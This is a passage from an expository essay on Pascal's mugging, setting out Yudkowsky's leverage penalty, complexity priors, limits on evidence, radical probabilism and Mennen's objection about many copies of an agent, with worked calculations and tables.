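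The proof also requires causal graphs to be finite. In an endless row of people numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, person 1 could control the fates of persons 10 to 19, person 2 those of persons 20 to 29, and person n those of persons 10n to 10n + 9. Everybody would then control ten fates, with no fate controlled by more than one person. This is impossible with finitely many people, because the average number of fates each person controls would have to be one or less. In an endless row, a googolplex could replace the ten, and controlling a googolplex fates would be ordinary. Yudkowsky suggests that if problems arise only when infinity is involved, infinity itself may be the problem. He may be right, but the universal prior includes short programs that run forever, so a designer who wants the proof to hold has to exclude them or find some way of measuring positions within them.

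Even in a finite world, the argument needs a limit on how many people could each change the same outcome. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* described a case without such a limit. The stranger runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each, he tells a few carefully selected people that for five dollars he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Nearly all of them refuse. Perhaps one person in a billion receives this offer, so the chance of having such leverage is about one in a billion, and a penalty of one in a googolplex seems unjustified.

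The example works best if each payment would stop the same specks. If every payment stopped different ones, each simulation would have to contain about a googolplex of specks, more than would fit in its inhabitants' eyes. Suppose instead that one speck is heading for one eye, and any of a googolplex earlier people could have prevented it by paying. The number c is then about a googolplex, and the bound is useless. Nobody is solely responsible for the speck, but because everyone else refuses, a single payment would have stopped it. So large effects can be common even when sole responsibility is rare. The proof also adds up the effects of only one agent's act, so it doesn't cover many copies of an agent that all choose alike.

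### A multiverse in which both penalties hold

The complexity penalty comes from the length of programs and the leverage penalty from the number of people, so Yudkowsky asked whether they might contradict each other. To show that they don't, he described a reality in which both would be correct. It is a version of the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematically possible structure exists, but Yudkowsky's version contains every universe that a program can compute. Each universe has a fixed amount of reality, 2⁻ᴷ for a program of K bits, divided among its causal nodes. In a universe with 3↑↑↑3 nodes, each node gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of the universe's share.

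Positions that control N others then hold at most 2⁻ᴷ × c/N of all reality. This bound is the combined prior. A lone controller in a universe much larger than N holds an even smaller share. An agent with this prior would be right about how common its own position is.

Yudkowsky calls the quantity that the universes share out "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name to remind himself that he doesn't understand it. He finds the arrangement not entirely implausible, because probabilities in quantum mechanics seem to behave similarly, with a fixed total spread over different outcomes. He notes that either every universe must have finitely many nodes or there must be some rule for dividing a finite amount among infinitely many nodes.

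In logic, a model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's statements are true, and any theory that has a model is consistent. The multiverse only has to show that the penalties are consistent in this sense. One reader objected that an untestable multiverse can't justify a decision about how to build an AI. Another explained that the multiverse might show that the penalties are consistent, that they arise fairly naturally, or both. Yudkowsky replied that he meant mainly the first, since the result still felt rather unnatural to him.

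Consistency alone is weak support for a prior. A multiverse in which half of each universe's reality belongs to its most influential node, with the rest divided equally, is also consistent, and an agent in it would be right to expect to be in charge. The leverage penalty would then not apply to the stranger's offer, and the sums would diverge again. So a model can show that a designer may use the combined prior without contradiction, but the case for preferring it to other consistent priors has to come from Hanson's argument.

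One critic considered the whole construction a clever patch. He argued that if the best available theories of belief and choice give absurd results when combined, one of them is wrong, and the next step is to find out which. Yudkowsky answered that he would be more worried if he couldn't picture a world in which the combination was correct.

### People, computations or paperclips

Hanson's argument depends on the number of people affected, but the stranger can make an enormous threat against just one person. A reader imagined a madman who claims to have an immortality drug, a spaceship that repairs itself and draws power from interstellar hydrogen, and proof that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. Unless the agent gives him five dollars, he will keep the agent on the ship in discomfort until the universe ends. Only the agent would suffer, so a penalty based on the number of people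 does nothing.

Yudkowsky answered by counting causal nodes. The story involves only one person, but that person lives for an immense number of centuries, and some node has to produce each moment of that life. A node near the start, on which all the later ones depend, is as rare as a person who controls 3↑↑↑3 others. Another reader argued similarly that if 3↑↑↑3 years of life lie ahead, it would be an extraordinary coincidence to find oneself in the first few decades. A third doubted that such reasoning works for moments of a single life, because someone in 2013 remembers being the person of 2012, but not the other way round, and so isn't like a stranger who might have woken up in any year.

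Another, more practical reply was that a ship that lasts 3↑↑↑3 years needs a chance of failure of about 1/3↑↑↑3 per year, which no amount of testing could establish. This is a good reason to disbelieve an engineer who promises such a ship, but it doesn't help an agent with a universal prior, because a program in which the ship never fails can be very short and so receives only a mild complexity penalty.

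The stake can grow in intensity as well as in number or duration. The stranger might offer one moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. Yudkowsky replied that a brain would need about 3↑↑↑3 atoms, or at least that many units of computation, to experience this, so the penalty would still apply. This may be true of pleasure, but it is an assumption about what can have value, and the proof depends on it. If a small computation could be worth an unlimited amount, a penalty based on the number of computations would not keep the sums finite.

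The hardest case for Hanson's argument involves no people except the agent. Suppose the agent wants only paperclips, no other such agent exists, and the stranger offers it 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips. Paperclips make no decisions, so the agent can't reason that it might just as easily have been one of them. In the original count, the number of fates equalled the number of people who might control them. Here there are 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips and one agent, so the average agent controls them all. In the usual story, the agent is the same kind of thing as the victims. The reader who raised this case thought this was an accident of the story, and a solution that relies on it can't be general.

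Counting nodes restores the penalty only if the agent starts by treating itself as a random node that could even have been a piece of wire. Two universes might have equally short descriptions, but one has 10⁸⁰ nodes and the other has N. Each contains a single node that wants paperclips and is listening to a stranger. If the agent might have been any node, its situation is N/10⁸⁰ times less probable in the second universe than in the first. But its situation is equally probable in both if it could only have been a thinking being, because each universe has only one. The penalty therefore depends entirely on which nodes the agent thinks it might have been, and it's not obvious why a thinking being should include pieces of wire.

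Another reader proposed that the agent should value paperclips as a fraction of all the paperclips that could exist. The stranger could then offer a utility of at most 1. This stops him, but by capping utility, so the prior no longer needs to penalize large offers.

The table shows which of the stranger's offers each way of counting penalises.

| What the prior counts | 3↑↑↑3 people saved | One victim, 3↑↑↑3 years | One moment, 3↑↑↑3 times as intense | 3↑↑↑3 paperclips |
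| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Yes | No | No | No |
| Centuries of life | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Causal nodes or computations | Yes | Yes | If intensity takes computation | If the agent could have been any node |
| Units of the agent's own utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it values paperclips |

Only the penalty in the last row guarantees convergence in every case. Hanson's argument supports it least, because an agent could not have been a unit of utility.

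A different response is to count only distinct lives. In the discussion under *Pascal's Muggle*, one reader pointed out that a human brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and that the number of its possible states, though exponential in that figure, is tiny compared with 3↑↑↑3. Nearly all the people the stranger promises to save would therefore be exact duplicates, and the reader wasn't sure he cared much about duplicates. The stranger could reply that he will save larger minds. The original problem would also return if the agent assigned even a slight probability to duplicates mattering equally, unless that probability were about one in 3↑↑↑3.

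### Are the beliefs being fitted to the values?

The reader who called probabilities a map of the world thought the penalty came from taking the agent's values as fixed and unbounded, finding that the expected utilities don't converge, and adjusting the probabilities until they do. He thought this was the wrong way round. In his view, a utility function exists to express preferences, so if it leads to bad choices, that is a reason to revise it, whereas only considerations about how reality might be should change a probability. Someone else replied that a designer can get either the utility function or the probabilities wrong, and saw no reason why errors in an agent's values should be easier to find than errors in its picture of the world.

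Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in 2007, before he accepted Hanson's idea. In the comments under *Pascal's Mugging*, he recalled that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to skip the calculation on the grounds that a disaster that kills so many people must have a low prior probability, because events do not become less probable as they become worse. He added that physics doesn't forbid small events from having large effects, and gave the example of the first molecule that copied itself in the ancient seas.

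The leverage penalty is compatible with both examples. It depends only on how many fates an agent controls, so it applies equally to rescues and disasters. For a physicist who might have destroyed a population of two billion, the penalty is about 31 bits, and ordinary experience of working on a bomb easily provides that much evidence. The first self-copying molecule had enormous leverage over later life, but it was one of a vast number of molecules, as we would expect from the argument.

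One reader went further and argued that the penalty is not an addition to probability theory. Suppose that an oracle puts the chance that aliens will arrive next year and appoint a random human Overlord of Earth at seven in a billion. Since there are seven billion candidates, each person's chance of becoming Overlord is one in a billion billion. On this view, an agent that believes the stranger without dividing by 3↑↑↑3 makes the same mistake as a person who estimates his chance of becoming Overlord without dividing by seven billion.

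The penalty should also apply to the other people in the alley, who hear the offer but have no power over its outcome. Among 3↑↑↑3 people, hardly anyone is ever within earshot of someone who controls all the rest, so the bystanders should find their own position almost as improbable as the agent's. If the penalty applied only to the person who has to decide, the bystanders could believe the stranger while the agent, with the same evidence, could not. They would also have to stop believing him as soon as they stepped forward to pay, which would clearly be changing their beliefs to suit a decision. The penalty is really for being in an improbable position, and having leverage is one way to be in such a position.

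This defence works for people, but it is weaker for the wider versions of the penalty. Suppose a human altruist and a paperclip maximiser hear the same stranger and have the same evidence. If each divides by the number of things it cares about, they will disagree about whether he is telling the truth only because they want different things. The objection is correct about that kind of penalty. Counting nodes avoids the disagreement because both agents get the same number, but their utilities are then not guaranteed to stay within that number.

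Yudkowsky also gave convergence as a separate reason for assigning the stranger's offer a tiny probability. He wrote that he could see no way for his expected utilities to converge unless that probability was about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less. When a reader asked why a decision theory should restrict the physical world, he answered that the only restriction was that things converge, and that reality might plausibly have to do so. But he allowed that an agent's uncertainty might have to converge even if reality doesn't.

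An agent can also apply the discount to its values instead of its beliefs. In 2007 Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion under *Pascal's Mugging*, suggested that an altruist should give each person a weight that falls with the length of the shortest description specifying the person's universe and their location in it. The weights of all the people in one universe can't add up to more than that universe's prior probability, so a program can't gain importance by generating more people.

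Yudkowsky asked whether his life would lose value as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. Dai said it would, but that everyone else's would lose value by the same factor, so no choice would change. Yudkowsky then asked whether he could make himself more valuable by building a huge arrow in orbit pointing at him. Dai admitted this was a more serious problem, though the arrow would raise the value of the people near him by almost as much.

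An agent ranks acts the same way whether it divides a hypothesis's probability by such a factor, N, or divides everything at stake under that hypothesis by N. But an agent with the factor in its prior would say that the stranger is almost certainly lying, while one with the factor in its values might say that he could well be telling the truth and that each of the 3↑↑↑3 people matters very little.

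## How an agent with these penalties responds to evidence

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers a stranger who backs his offer with evidence. The stranger asks for five dollars in return for saving a googolplex lives, and the agent refuses. A hole then opens in the sky, and the whole street can see him through it, seated at a console and pointing to a green button. The agent still refuses. It began with a probability of one in a googolplex that it could help so many people. Overcoming that prior would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex to one, and a hole in the sky falls far short. The agent can accept that the stranger runs the simulation, but nothing he does can persuade it that he will save a googolplex people.

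A probability of exactly zero can never rise under Bayes' rule. In practice, a probability of one in a googolplex can't rise enough to matter either, because the amount of evidence an agent can ever receive is limited.

### The most that a lifetime of evidence can prove

Yudkowsky assumes that a brain takes in one megabit of sensory data a second for a century, and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. A century is about 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime supplies about 3.16 × 10¹⁵ bits of data. The error rate limits what each of them can prove. Even if a hypothesis implies that the next bit must be 0, a fault will turn it into a 1 once in a trillion times. No single bit can therefore favour one hypothesis over another by more than about 10¹² to 1, or 40 bits of evidence. If the errors are independent, the largest possible likelihood ratio is

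(10¹²)^(3.16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 10^(3.8 × 10¹⁶)

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives a looser limit of 10^(10²⁶), with an exponent 2.6 billion times larger. The difference hardly matters here, because both limits are far smaller than a googolplex, which is 10^(10¹⁰⁰).

The true limit is probably lower than either figure. An agent with a universal prior also considers the hypothesis that its senses deliver pure noise, which gives every sequence of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A lifetime of data can favor another hypothesis over this one by a factor of at most 2^(3.16 × 10¹⁵), or about 10^(9.5 × 10¹⁴). Yudkowsky expects stranger explanations to become dominant well before that point, such as the agent being a Boltzmann brain, a mind that formed by chance with false memories of a past.

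Better senses would not help the agent much. Even if every atom in the observable universe were a sensor as fast and reliable as Yudkowsky's brain, the agent would need about 260,000 years to collect evidence with a likelihood ratio of a googolplex to one. No physical arrangement could collect evidence with a ratio close to 3↑↑↑3 to one.

The same limit can make the agent reject a well-supported scientific theory. In Yudkowsky's second example, the agent works at a physics institute, where a colleague discovers short equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent calculates that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Those people would never exist if present-day humans destroyed themselves, so the equations imply that present-day humans can affect a googolplex others, and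 the agent rejects the equations for that reason.

The colleague suggests that her actions might make no difference to that future, because their good and bad effects cancel out to the googolth decimal place. The agent replies that only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a number with a googol zeros by ten trillion removes only 13 of them.

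### Stakes the size of the reachable universe

An agent with a leverage penalty has no such trouble with the largest stakes that ordinary physics allows. Yudkowsky takes the galaxies within our reach to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms and supposes, very roughly, that they could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived on Earth so far, for at most a century or so each. If the fate of that future depends on them, and each unit of life has room for about ten decisive influences, the prior probability of being one of them is

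10 × 10¹¹ / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

Overcoming this penalty takes about 226 bits of evidence. The eyes deliver a million bits of data every second, so looking around a room is enough. If we take the universe at face value, only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries contain creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on an early Earth, so seeing the room favours being one of those creatures by about 10⁶⁹ to 1.

People often receive evidence this strong in conversation. Mark Xu puts the prior odds that a stranger is named "Mark Xu" at one in a million or less. Someone who has just heard him give that name would probably bet at 20 to 1 that it is on his driving licence. Hearing the name therefore provides a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or 24 bits, and ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength total more than 226 bits.

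Further claims to importance add little to the total penalty. Suppose a person thinks she is among the 10,000 people in history who contribute most to a project that prevents human extinction. Picking out 10,000 people from 10¹¹ adds about 23 bits. Nearly all the improbability comes from her being an early human, so anyone who rejects her claim because such influence is too rare should also doubt that she lives on Earth.

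She might be living in a simulation of the past. If experiences like hers occur in 10²⁰ simulations for every real case, her expected influence falls from 10⁶⁹ centuries of life to 10⁴⁹. But the leverage penalty requires only that her experiences be as rare as the influence she claims, which is possible for stakes of 10⁸⁰, so she doesn't have to conclude that she is in a simulation.

Yudkowsky also describes how a person can become a Muggle without any enormous numbers being involved. She starts with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something important, then dismisses every sign that she is succeeding because deluded people see such signs too. Only 20 bits of evidence would be enough to overcome that prior, but she accepts the improbability without question and doubts all the evidence against it.

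### Why the claimed number drops out

Between 10⁸⁰ and a googolplex, the agent passes from stakes it can come to believe in to stakes it can't. Its actions change more smoothly than its beliefs. The convergence proof rests on two limits: P(h) is at most 2^(−K(h)) × c/N(h), and the difference between acts a and b is at most N(h). After evidence e, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by P(e | h)/P(e), so

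Σ P(h | e) × |U(a, h) − U(b, h)| ≤ (c / P(e)) × Σ P(e | h) × 2^(−K(h)) ≤ c / P(e)

The last step holds because P(e | h) is at most one and the complexity weights add up to at most one. A single hypothesis contributes at most c × 2^(−K(h))/P(e), and neither limit depends on N.

Here P(e) is the probability of everything the agent has ever observed. This is tiny, so the limit over the agent's whole life is loose. The limit is more informative from one day to the next. Suppose the agent thinks in the morning that paying the stranger would save at most x lives in expectation. If it sees something in the afternoon to which it had given probability p, its new estimate is at most x/p. For example, an observation it had given a one-in-a-billion chance can raise that upper limit by at most a factor of a billion.

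For smaller stakes, the number does matter. Take c as 1, and let L be the likelihood ratio in favour of the stranger's story. The odds that he is telling the truth are then about A/N, where A = 2⁻ᴷ × L, and the expected number of lives saved is

A × N / (A + N)

When N is far below A, the agent believes him, and the expected number of lives saved is N. When N is far above A, the agent disbelieves him, but the expected number of lives saved is A. The table assumes a likelihood ratio of a billion and, for now, no complexity penalty.

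| Lives promised | Probability that the promise is true | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 999,000 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 500 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 999 million |
| 3↑↑↑3 | a billion in 3↑↑↑3 | 1 billion |

The essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors of this general kind because an agent that has one responds to positive reasons to think that an act has some particular small chance of an enormous effect, but ignores the argument that the probability can't be all that small because nobody can rule the effect out. For example, a voter in a close election with N voters has perhaps a 1/N chance of changing a result that matters to N people, and the prior leaves that calculation intact.

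The essay also proposes giving zero probability to any scenario in which an act has infinite value. That goes further than the leverage penalty requires, and it makes the agent a complete Muggle about such scenarios, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. One commenter preferred to ignore tiny probabilities, because he wouldn't want to keep disregarding an infinite effect if he came to have a good chance of causing it.

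Because N cancels, the physicist can end up protecting the future as if a theory were true while expecting her experiments to show that it is false. Suppose she can keep her ordinary view of the future by adding a clause to the new equations that stops anyone from computing with dark energy. The clause takes 100 bits and returns the stakes to 10⁸⁰. The combined prior overwhelmingly favours the theory with the clause, because 100 bits of added complexity reduce its prior far less than a leverage penalty of one in a googolplex would. But when she considers how her choices would affect the future, each theory contributes in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ alone, so the simple theory counts 2¹⁰⁰ times as much as the one with the clause.

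The laboratory bets would go badly for her if the simple theory were right. Each time engineers got more computation out of dark energy, she would accept the new figure and expect the growth to stop soon afterwards. Hanson's reasoning lowers the probability of the equations combined with her early position, but not of the equations alone, so she could instead accept them and conclude that she is one of the many people in a vast universe who merely hallucinate an early Earth. But then her telescope data would also be hallucinated, and she would have lost her reason for accepting the equations.

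### When the agent should pay five dollars

Yudkowsky points out that an agent still responds to evidence when it updates from the tiny prior. In his dialogue, a stranger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for five dollars, and the agent gives this a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. Then the sky opens, a sight the agent would have given less than one chance in a billion that morning. Its probability for the offer therefore rises to at least 10⁹/3↑↑↑3, so the expected benefit is at least a billion lives for five dollars. The agent hands over the money, while saying that the chance of the stranger telling the truth is still extremely small. If the stranger had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives on the same evidence, the agent would have valued the offer the same.

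This calculation uses the leverage penalty without the complexity penalty. Suppose that the stranger's story takes 200 bits to specify, which is generous to him. The expected number of lives becomes

10⁹ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵²

Now suppose that the agent could otherwise save a life for 5,000 dollars by giving to a charity. Five dollars then buys a thousandth of a life, so the agent should pay the stranger only if

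2⁻²⁰⁰ × L ≥ 1/1,000

In base-2 logarithms, the evidence must be at least 200 − log₂ 1,000, or about 190 bits. Evidence of a billion to one is about 30 bits, which is 160 bits short, so the agent should keep its money even after the sky opens. If c is 100 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 183 bits.

Once the evidence reaches the threshold, the amount the agent will pay rises quickly. At 200 bits it would pay $5,000, and at 220 bits about $5 billion, even though it would still give the stranger's claim odds of roughly a million in 3↑↑↑3.

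It is less clear how a stranger could supply 190 bits. The likelihood ratio compares his story with every other explanation of what the agent sees, and dreams, drugs and madness would all make it see holes in the sky more often than once in 2¹⁹⁰ mornings. Even if the agent could exclude those, it would have to consider a being who runs the simulation but is lying about the lives. Such a being might open the sky just as readily, and this hypothesis needs no leverage penalty because nobody's fate depends on the five dollars. If the liar takes K′ bits to specify, L cannot rise much above 2^K′, so the offer is worth at most about 2^(K′ − K) lives, however spectacular the display. With K at 200, the agent pays five dollars only if the liar's description is at least 190 bits long. The decision therefore depends on a difference of ten bits between two programs, which a change of programming language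 could easily alter.

### Reconsidering the prior

Yudkowsky found the paying agent less stupid than the Muggle, but he was uneasy that it hands over money while insisting that the money will almost certainly do nothing. He thought that if the sky opened, he would pay but also admit that he might have been wrong to give the story such a tiny prior, and he would listen carefully to what the stranger had to say about estimating probabilities.

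Some observations should not happen to an agent with a good prior. Suppose an agent writes down a hypothesis in advance, gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and then sees evidence that favours it by 10¹⁰ to 1. Bayes' rule raises the probability only to 10⁻⁹⁰, so the agent still considers the hypothesis almost certainly false. But if it is false, the chance of seeing evidence that favours it this strongly is at most one in 10¹⁰. At one test a day, the agent should expect to wait at least about 27 million years for this to happen. If it happens much sooner, a mistake in the prior is a better explanation than bad luck, unless the evidence is weaker than it looks. The hypothesis has to be written down beforehand because any hundred coin flips strongly favour the hypothesis that predicts their exact sequence, which nobody had in mind.

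In the dialogue, the stranger points out that Yudkowsky has just imagined being convinced by a hole in the sky. No evidence a person can receive has a likelihood ratio above 10^(10²⁶), so the stranger argues that his story must already have a probability of at least about 10^(−10²⁶), and that this probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives is easily worth five dollars.

The argument is valid for an agent that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the largest likelihood ratio it can receive is 10^(3.8 × 10¹⁶). For evidence to bring it to even odds on the googolplex, its prior must be at least about 10^(−3.8 × 10¹⁶). Multiplying a googolplex by that prior barely changes its exponent, so an agent with linear utility would pay before seeing any evidence. A prior low enough to make it refuse at that point would be too low for evidence to overcome.

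Yudkowsky responds by admitting that he is incoherent and arguing that any reasoner with limited computing power has to be. Suppose he gives a theorem X a probability of 50% because he can't tell whether it follows from his axioms. Somebody then shows him a lemma Y that looks true and seems to imply X, and he gives "X and Y" a probability of 90%. This is incoherent, because "X and Y" can't be more probable than X. When asked again about X, he answers 91%. The lemma gave him a better view of what his axioms imply, but no new evidence about the world. On his account, seeing a hole in the sky could likewise lead him to realize that he had miscalculated how complex or unnatural the stranger's story was.

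This is also why he insists on seeing the evidence. An open sky would be a sign that his prior was wrong, but a conversation about one isn't evidence of anything, since anybody can describe an open sky.

He also argues against the stranger that raising the probability of every claim a fallible person might be wrong about would make the total exceed one. This argument works against a demand to give each story one chance in a million, but not against a demand for 10^(−10²⁶), because far too few stories are short enough to tell for probabilities that small to add up to one.

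### Later work on changing one's mind

Formal work on bounded reasoning supports Yudkowsky's premise. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every truth implies that fact, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a coherent reasoner can't give a statement a lower probability than something that implies it. The reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated the digit.

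Their alternative is an algorithm that treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The algorithm sets prices so that no trading strategy a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this condition that the prices settle on consistent values, often become accurate long before a proof is found, and do not stick at 0 or 1 for statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

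An agent built this way could precisely represent doubts about what its own prior implies, but those doubts make it more vulnerable to the stranger's offer. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a correct calculation would give the story a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it must give the story a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰/100, and 3↑↑↑3 lives outweigh that. In the limit, the algorithm also gives every computable sequence at least a fixed fraction of its weight under the universal prior, which is the feature that makes unbounded expected utilities diverge. The algorithm only assigns probabilities and doesn't make decisions, and its inventors call it "ultimately impractical".

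The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already loosened Bayes' rule for other reasons. Suppose that a glimpse in poor light makes an agent 80% sure of some proposition A. Jeffrey's rule sets its new probability for any other proposition B to

0.8 × P(B | A) + 0.2 × P(B | not A)

Jeffrey's rule lets evidence be uncertain but keeps the conditional probabilities fixed, a condition called rigidity. Rigidity prevents the Muggle from coming to believe the mugger. Let A be "the sky has opened" and B be "the mugger will save a googolplex people". However sure the agent becomes of A, P(B | A) keeps the value the prior gave it. As Richard Bradley describes in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey denied that rigidity holds in general, and also that learning has any ideal, unbiased starting point. On his view, which he called radical probabilism, a rational agent may change P(B | A)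 itself, as Yudkowsky's proposal requires.

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, generalises Jeffrey's rule to give a more definite rule for such cases. He argues that rigid updating is wrong when learning that something is true also changes our view of how it came to be true. This applies to an open sky, which might be a projection, a delusion or the work of the stranger. But a rule for shifting probability among these explanations doesn't determine how much the last one should receive.

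Radical probabilism also keeps a constraint that supports the stranger's case. Brian Skyrms's martingale principle requires an agent's probability today to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. An agent that violated this principle would sell a bet today for less than it expected to pay for the same bet tomorrow. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it will see the sky open, and expects that it would then revise its probability for the stranger's offer to one in a million. Its probability for the offer today must be at least 10⁻¹⁵, and it should pay at once. Yudkowsky can reply that he doesn't know what he would conclude if the sky opened. That reply is less convincing from an AI whose program contains the revision rule, since the AI can apply the rule to an imagined open sky and find out what it would conclude.

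A designer also cannot just tell an ordinary Bayesian agent that its prior might be wrong. The obvious way to do this is to mix two priors, with a weight of 1 − ε on the combined prior and ε on one that penalises only complexity. If the sky opened, Bayes' rule would shift weight towards the second prior, and the agent could eventually believe the stranger. But the mixture gives his story a probability of at least ε × 2⁻ᴷ from the beginning, so the sums diverge for any positive ε.

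Yudkowsky conceded that his proposal was "formally a tad underspecified" as an instruction for an AI. A programmer would need to know how surprising an observation must be before the agent revises its prior, and what the new prior should be. Choosing the new prior is dangerous. Yudkowsky's own character, after paying the stranger five dollars, asks whether he can add another twenty and make more requests. If the new prior gives even one chance in a trillion that the 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, they outweigh everything else the agent cares about, and the stranger can get its entire fortune.

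Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, also refuses to pay before the sky opens and pays afterwards. His main reason is that an agent that pays on someone's word alone attracts liars, whereas nobody would open the sky to cheat someone out of five dollars, because doing so would cost more than that. A commenter objected that this reasoning fails without a leverage penalty, because the harm that liars do in the ordinary world is negligible beside even a minute chance of saving a googolplex lives.

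One of Mowshowitz's answers was to revise his prior much sooner than Yudkowsky does. Until somebody approaches him, he gives a genuine offer a probability as small as one in 3↑↑↑↑3. He raises this to a number that needs only one arrow as soon as somebody makes the claim, and raises it again if the sky opens. He would still refuse to pay until the sky opened, because he had chosen how to make decisions before he heard the claim and would not change that because of the new probability.

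## What changes when many copies of the agent make the same choice

The convergence proof for the combined prior sums the effects that one agent can have through one act. But if the agent is a program, it may have many copies. Copies with the same evidence make the same choice, so when one decides whether to pay the stranger, it in effect decides for all of them.

Suppose a world contains N copies of the agent, and exactly one of them meets a stranger who really will save all the others if it pays. Each copy has a 1/N chance of being that one, so by its own act it can expect to save

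1/N × N = 1 life

But if all N copies follow the rule "pay", the one that matters follows it too, and the rule saves

N × 1/N × N = N lives

Hanson was right that each copy has only a 1/N chance of holding the powerful position. But all N copies follow the same rule, so multiplying by N cancels the 1/N in the rule's total value.

Alex Mennen raised this objection to the leverage penalty in December 2017. He thought that an agent in such a strange situation should use updateless decision theory, which means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior and following it regardless of what the agent has learned since. His example is a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent. A being with power over the simulation disguises himself as an ordinary person, approaches one copy, and tells it his story without any proof. If that copy doesn't hand over five dollars, he kills all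 the others. No other copy ever hears or imagines such a story.

This hypothesis is very improbable, but only because it takes many bits to describe. The leverage penalty can't lower its probability to 1/3↑↑↑3, because the hypothesis doesn't require the agent to be the chosen copy. Hearing the story is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis, since almost no copy in such a world would hear it. But the agent ranked its policies before it heard anything, and under linear utility this one hypothesis seems to make paying the better policy.

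The copies need not be exact. Two agents that remember different breakfasts will still choose alike if breakfast has no bearing on the decision.

### Worlds that keep reversing the answer

A commenter replied that Mennen had not accounted for liars. If there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, ordinary liars will approach a great many of them, and a policy of paying loses five dollars each time. A world with many copies and ordinary liars is also far more probable than one with many copies and a hidden ruler.

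A rough calculation supports the commenter. Suppose one copy in ten billion meets a trickster, and that five dollars given to a good charity would save a thousandth of a life. In a world of N copies with tricksters but no real benefactor, the policy of paying loses N × 10⁻¹³ lives. In Mennen's world it saves N lives. Refusing is therefore better if the tricksters' world is more than 10¹³ times as probable as Mennen's, which is true if Mennen's takes more than about 43 extra bits to describe. Describing a hidden ruler with his own motives surely takes more than that.

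A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* had made a similar point with a lottery. On a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people, Catherine wins, and an official asks for her identity card. That day, one person in 3↑↑3 has dressed up as a lottery official to steal identity cards. There are therefore 3↑↑↑3/3↑↑3 impostors and only one real official, so Catherine should keep her card even if the prize is worth 3↑↑3 times as much to her as the card. The reader concluded that she needs no special penalty for being in an improbable place, because counting the impostors is enough.

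Mennen agreed that this was a good reply, then considered a larger world. In the table, N is 3↑↑↑3, and each real benefactor controls the fates of N copies.

| World | Copies of the agent | Copies that meet a real benefactor | Copies that meet an impostor | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | N | 1 | none | Pay |
| B | N | none | N/10¹⁰ | Refuse |
| C | N² | N | none | Pay |
| D | N² | none | N²/10¹⁰ | Refuse |
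| E | N³ | N² | none | Pay |

World C takes only a few more bits to describe than world A, because squaring a number is a short instruction. But a policy of paying saves N² lives in world C, which outweighs anything that can happen among the N copies in world B. World D then outweighs C for the same reason that B outweighed A, world E outweighs D, and so on without end.

Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. Unlike in that series, the swings in the agent's running total keep growing, because each pair of worlds is N times larger than the last. The answer depends on how the agent groups the terms. If it pairs A with B and C with D, every pair favours refusing, but if it sets A aside and pairs B with C and D with E, every pair favours paying.

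A designer could instruct the agent to compare worlds of equal population before moving on to larger ones. As in Hanson's count, the real benefactors in a world of fixed size can't control more lives than it contains, so the agent would refuse. But without that instruction, an agent with linear utility simply adds up lives and has no reason to compare the worlds in that order.

Applying the leverage penalty to policies doesn't help either. Dividing each hypothesis's probability by the number of fates that the policy controls would make the sums converge again, but Hanson's argument would no longer support the penalty. The argument depends on the fact that few people can hold a position of great influence, whereas in world C every copy follows the policy.

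Some readers of Mennen's original argument took it to show that people should pay. He rejected this in a follow-up and admitted that he had been wrong to look for an answer by considering only a few salient outcomes, because the answer depends on which outcome ends the list. He concludes that linear utility gives no ranking of paying and refusing, because the expected utilities don't converge. He takes this as a reason to give utility an upper bound.

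### Self-sampling and self-indication

An agent can also try to settle the question by asking which of the people in a world it is likely to be. Under the self-sampling assumption, it reasons as if it were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist, or from a chosen group of them called a reference class. Under the competing self-indication assumption, it weights each world's probability by the number of observers in that world who might be the agent.

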